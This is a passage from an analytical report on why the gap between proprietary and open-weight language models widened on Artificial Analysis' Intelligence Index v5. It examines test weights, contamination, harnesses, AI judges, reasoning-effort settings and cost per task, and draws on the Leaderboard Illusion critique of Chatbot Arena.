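*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) raised earlier concerns about ranking rules in a study of Chatbot Arena, one of the two rankings that Souissi follows. Visitors to that site put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the votes produce the ranking.

The study found that the Arena let some companies privately test many unreleased versions of a model and publish only the one that did best. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Publishing only the best result raises scores even if all the versions are equally good, because votes are noisy and the highest of 27 noisy results is usually too high.

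Developers learn from every Arena match what real users ask, which is useful for training their next model. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. In one experiment, training on Arena data improved a small model's results by up to 112% on a related test. The Arena also stopped showing many models to voters without announcing it, and it did this more often with open models than with proprietary ones.

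The Arena's operators rejected the charge of unfairness. They said that any developer could ask for tests before a release, and that it isn't unfair for one company to submit more versions than another. They disputed how the study had counted open models. They also pointed out that the 112% figure came from a separate, fixed set of questions with an AI judge, so it didn't measure a gain on the Arena itself. That last point is fair, but the point about access to tests is weaker, because an offer open to everyone still gives the most help to companies that can afford to build 27 versions.

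Several members of the research team worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the Arena. The most striking example in the study is Llama 4, an open-weight model, so the divide is not simply between proprietary and open models. The rules favoured large companies with the staff to use them, and most of those happened to sell proprietary models.

Little of this carries over directly to v5. Artificial Analysis gives every model the same questions, so it can't show one company's model to voters more often than another's. Private testing before release could carry over, however. If a developer can have several unfinished versions scored and choose which one to release, its published score will be partly luck. Artificial Analysis could settle the matter by reporting how many versions it tests for each developer and whether it publishes all the results.

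### What the index leaves out

A company choosing a model also cares about cost, where its data goes and whether it can adapt the model to its own work. Artificial Analysis counts none of these in the Intelligence Index. Open-weight models often do well on them, so a reader who treats the index as a buying guide will undervalue such models.

Artificial Analysis covers some of this elsewhere, and the comparison can look very different when price is included. In April it plotted models by intelligence and price and found that open-weight models made up 9 of the 13 on the frontier, the set of models for which no rival is both cheaper and more capable. That analysis used an older version of the index, and harder tests may since have pushed some of those open-weight models off the frontier.

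Artificial Analysis (2025) also introduced an Openness Index for use alongside its intelligence measure. It scores how freely others can get and use a model, and how much the developer reveals about making it. The score depends partly on the licences for weights, training data and code. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 scored 67 because the company released detailed technical reports, open-source tools and training datasets with the model. OLMo 3, from the research institute AI2, came with its data, its software and a full account of its training. A developer that publishes weights but withholds its data and code gets only partial credit.

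The Openness Index only partly addresses the complaint. It measures how open a developer has been, which matters a great deal to researchers. A hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own machines needs the weights and a suitable licence, but may not care about the training data. Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich von Modellen mit offenen Gewichten*, the German version of its page comparing open-weight models, lists the practical benefits of being able to host a model on one's own infrastructure and fine-tune it (train it further on one's own examples). The page can't score those benefits because they depend on the user.

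Fine-tuning is the biggest omission for anyone with a narrow task, because the firm tests models as they come from the developer. A company with thousands of good examples of one kind of report might fine-tune a cheap open-weight model to match a much stronger one on that report, and the index score would not reflect the improvement.

These freedoms are expensive to use with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Souissi puts the download at 1.56 terabytes. Just loading it into memory takes at least nine data-centre chips with 192 gigabytes each. Most customers will rent the model from a hosting company instead. They still benefit, because several hosts can compete on price and Moonshot can't withdraw the model from all of them, but they have to send their data to an outside company, much as they would with Claude.

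These points don't make Kimi's score of 46 wrong. Price and privacy are good reasons to choose a less capable model, but including them in a measure of ability would make the score harder to interpret.

### What people use and what they pay for

Artificial Analysis says in the v5 announcement that the index covers "tasks reflecting real-world usage today", and that description holds the index to a tougher test. If open-weight models are so far behind on the tasks people have, it seems odd that people use them so much.

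Software developers do use open-weight models. OpenRouter gives developers one connection to models from many companies and publishes statistics on the traffic. In November 2026, Chinese models led there in tokens processed (tokens are the words or pieces of words that models read and write). Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, though the two groups aren't the same. The web-hosting company Vercel runs a similar service. Open-weight models accounted for more than 70% of its tokens for the first time in October, a few days before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026).

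On OpenRouter in November, however, Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of the money spent on software implementation, and Kimi K3.1 Pro received 10.1%. Customers could switch between the two by changing a line in their settings, so the many who paid for Claude, the more expensive model, presumably thought it did the work better.

But spending is tokens multiplied by price, so a cheap model can process more tokens than an expensive one and still earn less. If Opus cost more than about 2.2 times as much per token as Kimi, then Kimi processed more tokens in that category. At five times the price, Kimi would have processed more than twice as many. Processing more tokens also doesn't necessarily mean doing more useful work. An agent stuck in a loop uses up tokens without making progress, and one busy app sorting millions of short messages can use more tokens than thousands of programmers.

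The two measures are consistent if people send routine work in bulk to cheap models and keep the expensive ones for hard jobs. In that case, v5 reflects the hard jobs much better than the routine work, because its tests are mostly long, difficult tasks. The individual tasks can reasonably be called "real-world", but the firm sets the tests' weights by judgement, without reference to how often each kind of task comes up, so the mix isn't a sample of what people ask models to do.

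Routing platforms' customers are an unusual sample because they want to switch between models, which probably makes them more sensitive to price and more willing to try a new Chinese release. The platforms' figures exclude a bank that has a contract with Anthropic, a programmer who pays OpenAI a monthly subscription, and a laboratory running DeepSeek on its own machines, so they miss a lot of use of both proprietary and open-weight models. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open models, calls measuring their adoption "often opaque and hard". Data from OpenRouter and Vercel can show that many developers find open-weight models good enough for much of their work, but not what share of all AI use those models have or whether Kimi could have done the jobs that customers gave to Opus.

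## Which tests produce the 12 points

Four of the nine tests in v5 produce nearly all of the 12-point gap. A test's contribution to the gap is the difference between the two models' scores multiplied by the test's weight. On HLE-Diamond, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 68% and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 37%. The test has 10% of the weight, so the 31-point difference adds 3.1 points to the gap.

| Test | Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Difference | Weight | Points of the gap | Private? |
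|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 59 | 34 | 25 | 15% | 3.75 | No |
| HLE-Diamond | 68 | 37 | 31 | 10% | 3.1 | No |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 46 | 25.5 | 20.5 | 15% | 3.1 | Yes |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 61 | 45 | 16 | 10% | 1.6 | Yes |
| These four together | 57 | 34 | 23 | 50% | 11.5 | |
| The other five together | about 59 | about 58 | about 1 | 50% | about 0.5 | |

Kimi's FrontierCode score comes from 杨, and the other test scores come from the launch announcement by Artificial Analysis. The last row is each model's total minus its points from the four tests. Opus gets 28.7 of its 58 points from those tests, which leaves 29.3 for the other five. The same subtraction leaves 28.9 for Kimi.

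Kimi is about level with the leading proprietary model on half of the index and 23 points behind on the other half. A reader who saw only the overall scores, 58 and 46, would probably think Kimi was somewhat worse at everything.

The index scores are rounded to whole numbers, so the true gap could be anywhere from 11 to 13 points. Most of the test scores are rounded too. With this rounding, the other five tests together could add up to 2 points to the gap or reduce it by up to 1.

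The two models may not score the same on each of those five tests. Kimi leads Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67%, which narrows the gap. Opus's lead on AA-Omniscience probably widens it. Opus has a net score of 48 on that test, which adds points for right answers and subtracts points for made-up ones.

AA-Briefcase also tends to show small gaps because of how the firm converts its Elo ratings. Terminal-Bench-Science, which has the same weight, adds 3.75 points to the gap. For AA-Briefcase to add as much, Opus would need to lead Kimi by 500 Elo points, which means winning about 95% of their pairings. Some real differences in office work may therefore barely affect the index.

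The pattern is much the same for GPT-6 Astra as for Opus. Astra leads Kimi by 11 points on the index, and the same four tests account for as much as 12 points, so Kimi is probably level or slightly ahead on the other tests.

Among the models that people could download on launch day, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 trails Opus by 26 index points, and its weakness, unlike Kimi's, runs through the whole index. It scores 13% on Terminal-Bench-Science and 28% on FrontierCode, which together account for 9.6 of the 26 points. The other seven tests account for about 16 index points, and DeepSeek's scores on them average 23 points lower than Opus's.

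### How the four tests work

**HLE-Diamond** is the closest to a written exam. A model answers each question once, and a second model checks its answers against the official ones. Opus and Astra both score 78% on the reasoning half, but Opus scores 58% on the knowledge half and Astra scores 50%.

A model without tools can answer a knowledge question only if the fact is in its weights. Most people let a model search, so the knowledge half of the test probably overstates the difference they would notice. This caveat applies less to the reasoning half.

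Artificial Analysis gives text-only models only the text of the 272 questions that include images, but still scores them on all 1,000 questions. This could lower a text-only model's index score by up to 2.7 points. It affects Kimi's score only if Artificial Analysis ran Kimi without images.

The original Humanity's Last Exam had mistakes in its answer key, which narrow the gaps between models. If a tenth of the official answers were wrong, each model would lose about a tenth of its correct answers, and a 31-point difference would shrink to 28. The Center for AI Safety maintains a cleaned-up public version, HLE-Rolling, which also swapped some easy questions for harder ones. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* describes HLE-Rolling as a replacement for when models reach the original's "noise ceiling", where faulty questions hide further progress. Correcting the key alone would have added only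 about 0.3 points to the index gap, so any large change more likely came from the harder questions.

**Terminal-Bench-Science** contributes the most to the gap. The Terminal-Bench team reports that researchers proposed 920 tasks from their own work, reviewers approved 464 for development, and 70 were released. For each finished task, one group of reviewers checked the science, another the software, and a final reviewer the overall quality. The tasks include fitting models to data, reconstructing images, calibrating sensors and proving theorems. A model has to produce the actual result, such as a working simulation or a set of corrected measurements.

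Reviewers used Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to set the difficulty, rejecting tasks that the best models could already solve easily. If anything, this should have lowered Anthropic's and OpenAI's scores, because it removed tasks their models could solve. But in the team's own runs in August, Opus 5 solved 30.0% of the tasks and Kimi K3 solved 7.1%, a difference of 23 points. Their successors are now 25 points apart. The gap has existed since the test came out, well before the index included it.

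The test has only 70 tasks, so each one is worth 1.4 points. The leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* gives error margins of a little over 3 points for each of the top two models. These margins put the order of Astra and Opus in some doubt, but they can't account for a 25-point difference.

More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks in **FrontierCode 2.0** for Cognition, and each spent over 40 hours per task. The tasks include ordinary fixes and features, security patches, and performance work. Grading combines hidden software tests with a list of criteria, some of which an AI judge assesses. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the previous version's criteria covered correct behaviour, no damage to existing features, clean builds and style, and adherence to the project's conventions.

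Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes the "blocking" criteria as those that a maintainer would treat as a hard stop in a review. Failing any one of them can reduce a score to zero. A change that meets them all earns a weighted score and can still lose points for lesser faults, so Opus's score of 46% means that at least 46% of its attempts would have been acceptable.

The zero rule magnifies small differences between models, as long tasks do. If a task had ten independent blocking checks, a model that passed each check 93% of the time would pass all ten in 48% of attempts, while one that passed each check 87% of the time would pass all ten in 25%. These rates are close to the scores of Opus and Kimi, though the real checks are surely not independent.

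A standard based on running tests alone would be too lenient, but FrontierCode's rule may be too harsh. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined changes that AI agents had written for an older coding test, SWE-bench Verified, and found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that passed its automatic checks. But METR also warned that the agents, unlike human developers, had no chance to respond to feedback. The same limit applies to FrontierCode, where a change that fails one blocking check scores the same as a hopeless one, even if ten more minutes of work after a reviewer's comment might fix it.

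The test measures how often a model gets a job fully right without help, which matters a lot to someone who wants to leave an agent alone overnight but less to a programmer who reads every change. Gemini 4 Argon falls as far behind Opus on this test as Kimi does, so being open-weight doesn't explain this part of the gap.

**CritPt v2** contributes the least of the four. Physicists wrote its problems from unpublished research-level material, and the version in the index corrects errors and vague wording in the original. A model has up to 50 turns and an offline Python sandbox with the usual scientific libraries. It must submit a derivation and a final answer, which can be a number, a formula or a working function. The final answer goes to a server run by the test's creators. Each model attempts every problem five times.

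The index has 40 problems, so the 16-point gap between Opus and Kimi equals between six and seven problems. Leaving out the 30 easiest problems widened the headline gap by at most about 0.7 points, unless Kimi beats Opus on them.

### The public tests show the wider gap

HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science are outside the private 60% of the index. Anyone can download the HLE-Diamond questions, and Harbor's download page, *Terminal-Bench Science*, lists all 70 science tasks as public.

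These two public tests account for 6.85 of the 12 points, or 57%. FrontierCode and CritPt, which are private and have the same combined weight, account for 4.7. If leaked questions had inflated Kimi's score until private tests removed that advantage, the gap should be wider on the private tests.

The two tests that v5 added allow an unusually clean comparison of private and public testing, because both involve long agentic tasks and each has 15% of the weight. Proprietary models lead open-weight models by 20.5 points on the private test and 25 on the public one.

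Even if secrecy were the whole reason for Kimi's poor result on FrontierCode, it would explain only 3.1 of the 9 points by which the gap grew. The true figure is probably much smaller. FrontierCode is also not completely secret. Its tasks come from public projects, and for many of them a version of the real fix is online. However, Cognition rewrote or amended the reference solution in 80% of the tasks, and a scanner gives zero to any attempt in which the model looked up the answer.

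A supporter of the contamination explanation could fairly reply that Terminal-Bench-Science, which came out in August, is new enough to work as well as a secret test, because its tasks haven't had time to leak. But Kimi K3.1 Pro came out a month after Opus 5.5, so Moonshot had more time than Anthropic to train on the tasks.

The reply works less well for HLE-Diamond. Its creators refined questions from an exam that had been public since early 2025, so a model that had memorised the old exam should have kept much of the benefit. Kimi scored 37%. (Opus could have memorised more of the exam than Kimi did, which would make the gap misleading in the other direction. But Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 also score 60% or more, so several models would have to share the problem.)

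The best evidence for contamination among the component scores is the contrast between the two terminal tests, which Artificial Analysis runs in the same harness and marks by the same all-or-nothing rule. Kimi comes first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where leaks may well have helped it, but is far behind on the newer science test. The weight of Terminal-Bench 4.0 didn't change in October, so any help from leaks didn't widen the gap.

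Kimi's results also fit the simpler explanation that the model is weak at hard science, whether the questions are public or private and whether the task takes one reply or a thousand steps. HLE-Diamond, Terminal-Bench-Science and CritPt all depend on advanced academic knowledge, mostly scientific, and together account for 8.45 of the 12 points.

### What the three removed tests had been doing

The five tests on which Kimi and Opus are roughly level were also in v4.3, with at least as much weight. If they contributed about half a point to the gap then too, the other 2.5 points came from the other half of v4.3. That half consisted of Humanity's Last Exam, the original CritPt, GDPval-AA and SciCode at 10% each, AA-LCR at 5%, and 5 percentage points of GDP.pdf's weight that were later removed.

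Opus averaged about 57 on this half of v4.3 and averages 57 on the tests that replaced it. Kimi's average fell from about 52 to 34. These averages are estimates from rounded scores, and AA-Omniscience changed slightly between versions, but those effects are too small to explain an 18-point fall.

Removing the three tests would not have changed the gap much by itself. If Opus and Kimi had scored the same on them, dropping them and scaling up the rest would have raised the gap from 3 points to 4. The gap would have risen to 5.7 if Kimi had averaged 5 points higher on the three tests, and fallen to 2.3 if Opus had averaged 5 points higher.

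Their replacements mattered far more. FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science now contribute 6.8 points to the gap. The tests that previously held that weight contributed at most 2.5 points, assuming Kimi was not ahead of Opus on the old versions of CritPt and Humanity's Last Exam. On that assumption, the swap accounts for at least 4.3 of the 9 points by which the gap widened, and the upgrades to CritPt and Humanity's Last Exam account for the rest.

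The design of the removed tests also tended to keep gaps small. SciCode breaks a scientific programming problem into steps, gives the model background notes written by a scientist, and awards credit for each step. In Terminal-Bench-Science, the model has to work out the steps itself and gets no credit for a nearly correct result. GDPval-AA used Elo ratings, which the firm scaled before adding them to the index. AA-LCR tested models on documents they were given, so it required careful reading more than knowledge.

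SciCode may have been due for retirement anyway. Just before v5 came out, Artificial Analysis marked the test as "under review" in *Modellvergleich*, the German version of its model comparison.

### How much depends on the weights

The table below shows what the gap would have been if the firm had weighted the same nine tests differently. It assumes, for simplicity, that Opus and Kimi score the same on each of the five tests outside the main four. Under that assumption, the published weights give a gap of 11.5 points.

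| Weighting | Gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|
| v5 as published | 11.5 |
| All nine tests count equally | 10.3 |
| Public tests only | 17.1 |
| Private tests only | 7.8 |
| No science tests | 8.2 |
| Knowledge work counts for half, the other areas for a sixth each | 7.7 |

Weighting the tests equally hardly changes the result. The gap would have been less than half as wide on an index of private tests alone as on an index of public tests alone, which counts against blaming private tests for the gap. Kimi's lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0 would bring the two gaps closer together, but the private-test gap would be larger only if Kimi led Opus by about 20 points on that test.

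A company that wants a model for office work could reasonably treat the gap as 8 points, and a physics laboratory could reasonably treat it as more than 12. None of these weightings reduces the gap to the 3 points of v4.3. To do that, the four tests on which Kimi is behind would have to carry about 13% of the weight instead of 50%.

### Which kinds of model fell most

Kimi lost 9 points from the change, more than Opus, Astra or Gemini 4 Argon, but its drop alone doesn't show that Chinese open-weight models lost the most.

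Other open-weight models seem to have dropped at least as far. At least three scored 42 or more on v4.3 in September, but no open-weight model scored above 32 when v5 came out. Unless Artificial Analysis left some of those three out of its new runs, each fell by 10 points or more.

Cognition's runs of the old and new FrontierCode give a finer comparison, because they cover the same eight models on both versions.

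| Model | Type | Country | Points lost from 1.1 to 2.0 | Share of its old score that it kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Proprietary | US | 9.1 | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Proprietary | US | 10.5 | 80% |
| Grok 4.7 | Proprietary | US | 19.0 | 60% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Proprietary | US | 21.2 | 55% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | Proprietary | US | 22.7 | 52% |
| SWE-2 | Proprietary | US | 26.1 | 48% |
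| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open-weight | China | 24.6 | 44% |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | China | 26.5 | 40% |

The two Chinese models kept the smallest share of their scores, but only slightly less than SWE-2, Cognition's own coding model. Astra and Grok, by contrast, are 20 percentage points apart.

Both open-weight models in that table are Chinese, so the table can't show whether openness or country matters more. Country would be the better explanation only if American open-weight models fell less than Chinese ones, and Cognition's remarks suggest the opposite. Cognition saw a lot of room for improvement in open models, "even more so for western OSS models" (OSS means open-source software).

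The overall index scores agree with Cognition. The table below is from Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较*, the Chinese version of its page on open-weight models, as it stood in November. It gives each model's total parameters and its active parameters, which are the ones a large modern model uses for each word it writes.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Country | Parameters (active) | Score on v5 |
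|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | China | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | DeepSeek | China | 552 billion (16 billion) | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China | 753 billion (40 billion) | 32 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | US | 594 billion (17 billion) | 31 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | China | 1 trillion (42 billion) | 30 |
| Ling 3.1 Flash 1019 | InclusionAI | China | 560 billion (25 billion) | 30 |
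| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | France | 1.1 trillion (52 billion) | 26 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba | China | 27 billion (all) | 20 |
| Beam 1.0 | Reflection | US | 501 billion (23 billion) | 18 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | NVIDIA | US | 120 billion (12 billion) | 14 |

Chinese models hold most of the top places. The best American model, Inkling 2 Small, is 2 points behind a DeepSeek model of about the same size, and the other two American models score far lower. If Chinese models lost more points in October, part of the reason may be that they started with higher scores. Nemotron, now at 14, would have had to score 23 on v4.3 to fall as far as Kimi did.

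Model size is only loosely related to score. Kimi is by far the largest model and has the highest score, but the four models with 500 to 600 billion parameters have scores ranging from 18 to 33. Qwen3.8 27B scores higher than Beam 1.0, which is more than eighteen times as large.

Small proprietary models also do badly on the tests that opened the gap. Claude Haiku 5.5 gets 20% on Terminal-Bench-Science, well below Kimi's 34%. In the August runs of the same test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna solved 3.3% of the tasks and the proprietary Grok 4.6 solved 7.1%, the same as Kimi K3. On FrontierCode, GPT-6 Luna is level with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The models that lost little or nothing in October were the strongest ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, and this distinction matches the falls better than openness, country or size does.

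## Which models were compared and how they were run

The headline gap of 12 points includes Kimi K3.1 Pro among the open-weight models. The released-weights gap of 26 points excludes Kimi because nobody could download it on launch day.

Counting Kimi early was reasonable because Moonshot had also launched Kimi K3 before publishing its weights, then released them on 27 July as promised (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). It also released the K3.1 Pro weights as promised. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that they were on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and that Huawei had announced support for running Kimi on its chips. Europa Press' *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reported the release the same day. The release made the 26-point figure out of date after eight days.

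TechNode doesn't name the licence, and Moonshot hasn't always used a standard one. In 2025, it released Kimi K2 under a modified version of the permissive MIT licence, which required products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. Such a condition matters to a large company but doesn't affect the index, because Artificial Analysis considers only whether the weights are public.

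### The same rule on both versions

The 3-point gap on v4.3 and the 26-point gap on v5 aren't comparable, because only the first includes K3.1 Pro. The table applies each rule to both versions.

| Which models count as open-weight | Gap on v4.3.2 | Gap on v5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro included | 3 | 12 | 9 |
| Only models people could download before v5 came out | At most 14 | 26 | At least 12 |

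The 14-point gap is between Opus, which scored 58 on v4.3.2, and Kimi K3, which scored 44 according to Franzen. Newer models from DeepSeek and Xiaomi may have scored above 44, in which case the old gap was smaller and grew by more than 12 points. So the gap widened by at least as many points without K3.1 Pro as with it. But the gap for released weights roughly doubled, which is a much smaller proportional increase than going from 3 to 12.

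Artificial Analysis may not yet have run Kimi K3 on v5, in which case Kimi K3 might also have been able to beat the 32 points of the best downloadable models. The firm was still working through older models. On 2 November, 87 of the models in Raschka's gallery had a page on the firm's site, but only 15 had a v5 score.

K3's score can be estimated from that of K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI's further-trained version of the same model. K3 scored 54 points lower than K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, about 27 lower on Terminal-Bench-Science, 15 lower on AutomationBench-AA, 8 lower on FrontierCode and 5 lower on the old Humanity's Last Exam. These differences come to about 12 points when multiplied by the v5 weights, which puts K3 at about 34. Its score would be lower still if K3.1 Pro is also better on the remaining tests. The estimate is rough because the scores come from several testers. Still, the released-weights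 gap was probably at least 24 points even if the firm had left K3 out.

### How much effort settings matter

Claude Opus 5.5 scores 23 points lower at low effort than at max, a difference almost twice the headline gap between proprietary and open-weight models. At low effort, it would be 11 points behind Kimi.

Reasoning effort affects scores more on v5 than on v4.3. Artificial Analysis reports that the spread between low and max effort grew from 20 to 29 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 10 to 20 points for GPT-6.1 Sol. This is probably because v5 has more long tasks, on which a model can use extra reasoning to check its work and try again. In the switch to v5, Sol lost 10 points more at low effort than at max, and Kimi lost 9 points more than Opus. A model that benefits less from extra reasoning could therefore have fallen behind on v5 without being worse at short questions.

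This isn't unfair to open-weight models, because they also have high settings and the firm used them. Kimi offers low, medium and max, as Willison found when trying it, and Artificial Analysis ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 at max.

The announcement doesn't give a setting for Kimi. It was probably a high one, because Kimi produced 150 million output tokens on v4.3.2, compared with a median of 87 million for comparable models. Kimi also scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, slightly above the 65.7% that Moonshot published, and Moonshot had an incentive to report a strong result.

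The amount of reasoning allowed at "max" varies by company because each developer decides how long its model can reason at each setting. A comparison at max therefore shows how models perform with the most reasoning each developer offers. For people with a budget, comparing models by cost is fairer.

### Harnesses

Artificial Analysis uses different software for different tests and gives models between one and five attempts at each task.

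| Test | Harness | Tasks or questions | Attempts at each | Graded by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Stirrup | 91 | 1 | AI judges |
| AutomationBench-AA | The test's own | 657 | 1 | Automatic checks |
| GDP.pdf | None | 100 | 5 | AI judge |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Stirrup | 132 | 3 | Automatic checks and AI judge |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | mini-swe-agent | 66 | 3 | Automatic checks |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | mini-swe-agent | 70 | 3 | Automatic checks |
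| CritPt v2, hard subset | Stirrup | 40 | 5 | The test creators' server |
| AA-Omniscience | None | 3,000 | 1 | AI judge |
| HLE-Diamond | None | 1,000 | 1 | AI judge |

Stirrup is the firm's own open-source harness. In AA-Briefcase, for example, it gives the model tools for running code and, if the model accepts image input, viewing images, as well as a way to submit finished files or give up. The other harness, mini-swe-agent, lets the model type commands and always shows it the full transcript of its work so far.

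Anthropic and Moonshot both sell coding agents with their own harnesses, and a model may work better in the harness its developer built for it. Running all the models in a common harness removes that advantage, but some may lose more than others.

The best available check on Artificial Analysis's runs is a table of scores that Moonshot published with Kimi's launch. In that table, every model scored 4 to 5 points higher on Terminal-Bench-Science than it did in Artificial Analysis's runs.

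| Model | Moonshot's table | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.1% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.3% | 59% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 38.1% | 34% |

On the test that contributes most to the overall gap, Kimi is 25.2 points behind Opus in one column and 25 in the other, so the different set-up seems to have changed the scores but left the gap about the same. Franzen warns that Moonshot combined its own results with scores published elsewhere, and that the agent software varied. A proper measurement would require running both models on the same tasks with several kinds of agent software, including each developer's own.

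Limits on time and memory could also favour one side. FrontierCode and both terminal tests have time limits, so a slow model may run out of time on a task it could have finished. This could affect Moonshot's models, since Kimi K3 took nearly an hour per task on AA-Briefcase in July, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026). But K3.1 Pro produced 77 tokens per second in October, just below the average of 81, and came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which also has time limits.

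A full transcript can also grow too long for a model to read. Kimi and most other leading open-weight models can take in about a million tokens at once, but the largest Qwen3.8 model is limited to 262,000. A long run on the science tasks could exceed that limit.

### Hosts and judges

A proprietary model normally runs on its developer's servers or a chosen partner's. Any company can host an open-weight model, and some do so badly. They may store the weights at lower precision to save memory, or make mistakes in the code that passes commands between the model and its tools. Moonshot has published Kimi Vendor Verifier for checking other companies' versions of its models.

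Poor hosting by other companies is very unlikely to explain the headline gap. When v5 came out, Moonshot had offered K3.1 Pro only through its own apps and API, so Artificial Analysis almost certainly tested the version Moonshot ran. Hosting is more relevant to the released-weights gap, because many companies host DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich großer KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten*, a German-language page, lists 30 hosts for the DeepSeek model and 22 for Kimi. Testing the DeepSeek model on several of its hosts and on DeepSeek's own service would show how much the choice of host affects the results.

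According to the firm's page on the model, Kimi accepts images, so it should have avoided the disadvantage that text-only models have on HLE-Diamond and GDP.pdf.

All the AI judges are proprietary models made by Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. For AA-Briefcase, the firm uses panels with one judge from each company to reduce any bias towards a judge's own family of models. This helps keep the panels from favouring one of the three companies over the others, but no judge belongs to the same family as Kimi.

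If the judges were biased against models from other developers, the bias should be clearest on AA-Briefcase, where they decide which of two pieces of work is better. Yet Kimi K3 came second on that test in July, with a rating of 1,543 against 1,574 for Claude Fable 5, and was rated slightly higher for quality of analysis. On HLE-Diamond, a judge only has to decide whether an answer matches the official one, which leaves little room for bias. FrontierCode leaves more because GPT-6 Luna judges part of the work, but that judge ranked an Anthropic model first, ahead of OpenAI's best.

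### How precise the gap is

Chance affects every score, because a model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. On Terminal-Bench-Science, each model attempts each of the 70 tasks three times, for 210 attempts in total. If Opus had an independent 59% chance of success on each attempt, the standard error of its score (the typical size of the variation due to chance) would be the square root of 0.59 × 0.41 ÷ 210, or 3.4 percentage points. Kimi's would be 3.3 points, and the standard error of the difference between their scores would be 4.7 points. Since the test has 15% of the weight, 4.7 points on the test equal 0.7 points on the index.

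Doing the same for the other tests, with a guess for AA-Briefcase's Elo ratings, gives a standard error of about 1.2 points for the whole gap. By this estimate, if the firm ran both models again on the same tasks, the gap would fall between about 10 and 14 points 95% of the time. The true range is probably narrower, because models tend to solve the same tasks each time.

However, more attempts can't make up for a small number of tasks. CritPt has only 40 problems in the index, and each terminal test has about 70 tasks. If the test makers had written different tasks of the same kind, the gap could plausibly have been from 8 to 16 points. This range is somewhat wide because it doesn't account for both models facing the same tasks, but even its low end is well above the 3-point gap in v4.3.

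Repeating a test also can't remove errors caused by its setup. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and publishes a standard error with each score. In one case, its average over 16 runs still differed from scores reported elsewhere, which it attributed to evaluation settings. It noted that testers often don't report the prompt or the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

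### What a task costs

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* calculates cost per task by multiplying the number of tokens a model uses by their price, then averaging the results using each test's weight in the index. The price is either what the developer charges or the median across hosts. A model with cheap tokens can therefore be expensive to use if it uses many of them.

| Model and setting | Type | Score on v5 | Cost per task |
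|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | Proprietary | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | Proprietary | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, max | Proprietary | 55 | $1.27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | Proprietary | 35 | $0.98 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, max | Proprietary | 51 | $0.96 |

The announcement gives no cost for Kimi on v5, but on v4.3.2 Kimi cost $2.11 per task. *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴* (송, 2026), an article on the Korean news site Wikitree, put the cost of Opus at 2.8 times as much, or about $5.90. Opus's tokens cost twice as much as Kimi's, and the rest of the difference suggests that Opus used about 40% more tokens, so some of its lead came from doing more work on each task.

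The cost of Opus rose by about 70% between the two versions. If Kimi's rose by the same proportion, Kimi costs about $3.60 per task on v5. Opus has settings that cost $0.98 and $10.04 per task. If its score rises by the same amount each time the cost doubles, Opus would score about 48 at $3.60, only 2 points more than Kimi. This estimate could be too low for Opus, because the first increases in effort often help the most.

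Kimi compares much less well with OpenAI's cheaper models. GPT-6.1 Sol has the same token prices as Kimi ($2 per million for input and $10 for output), but it scores 9 points higher and costs $1.27 per task. If the estimate of $3.60 per task for Kimi is right, Kimi uses nearly three times as many tokens as Sol. So Kimi is close to Opus at equal cost but well behind the best proprietary model at that price.

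### Whether open-weight models are still cheaper

By December, the comparison had become worse for some Chinese models. 虎嗅网's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01. The article concludes that China's leading models have almost entirely lost their price advantage.

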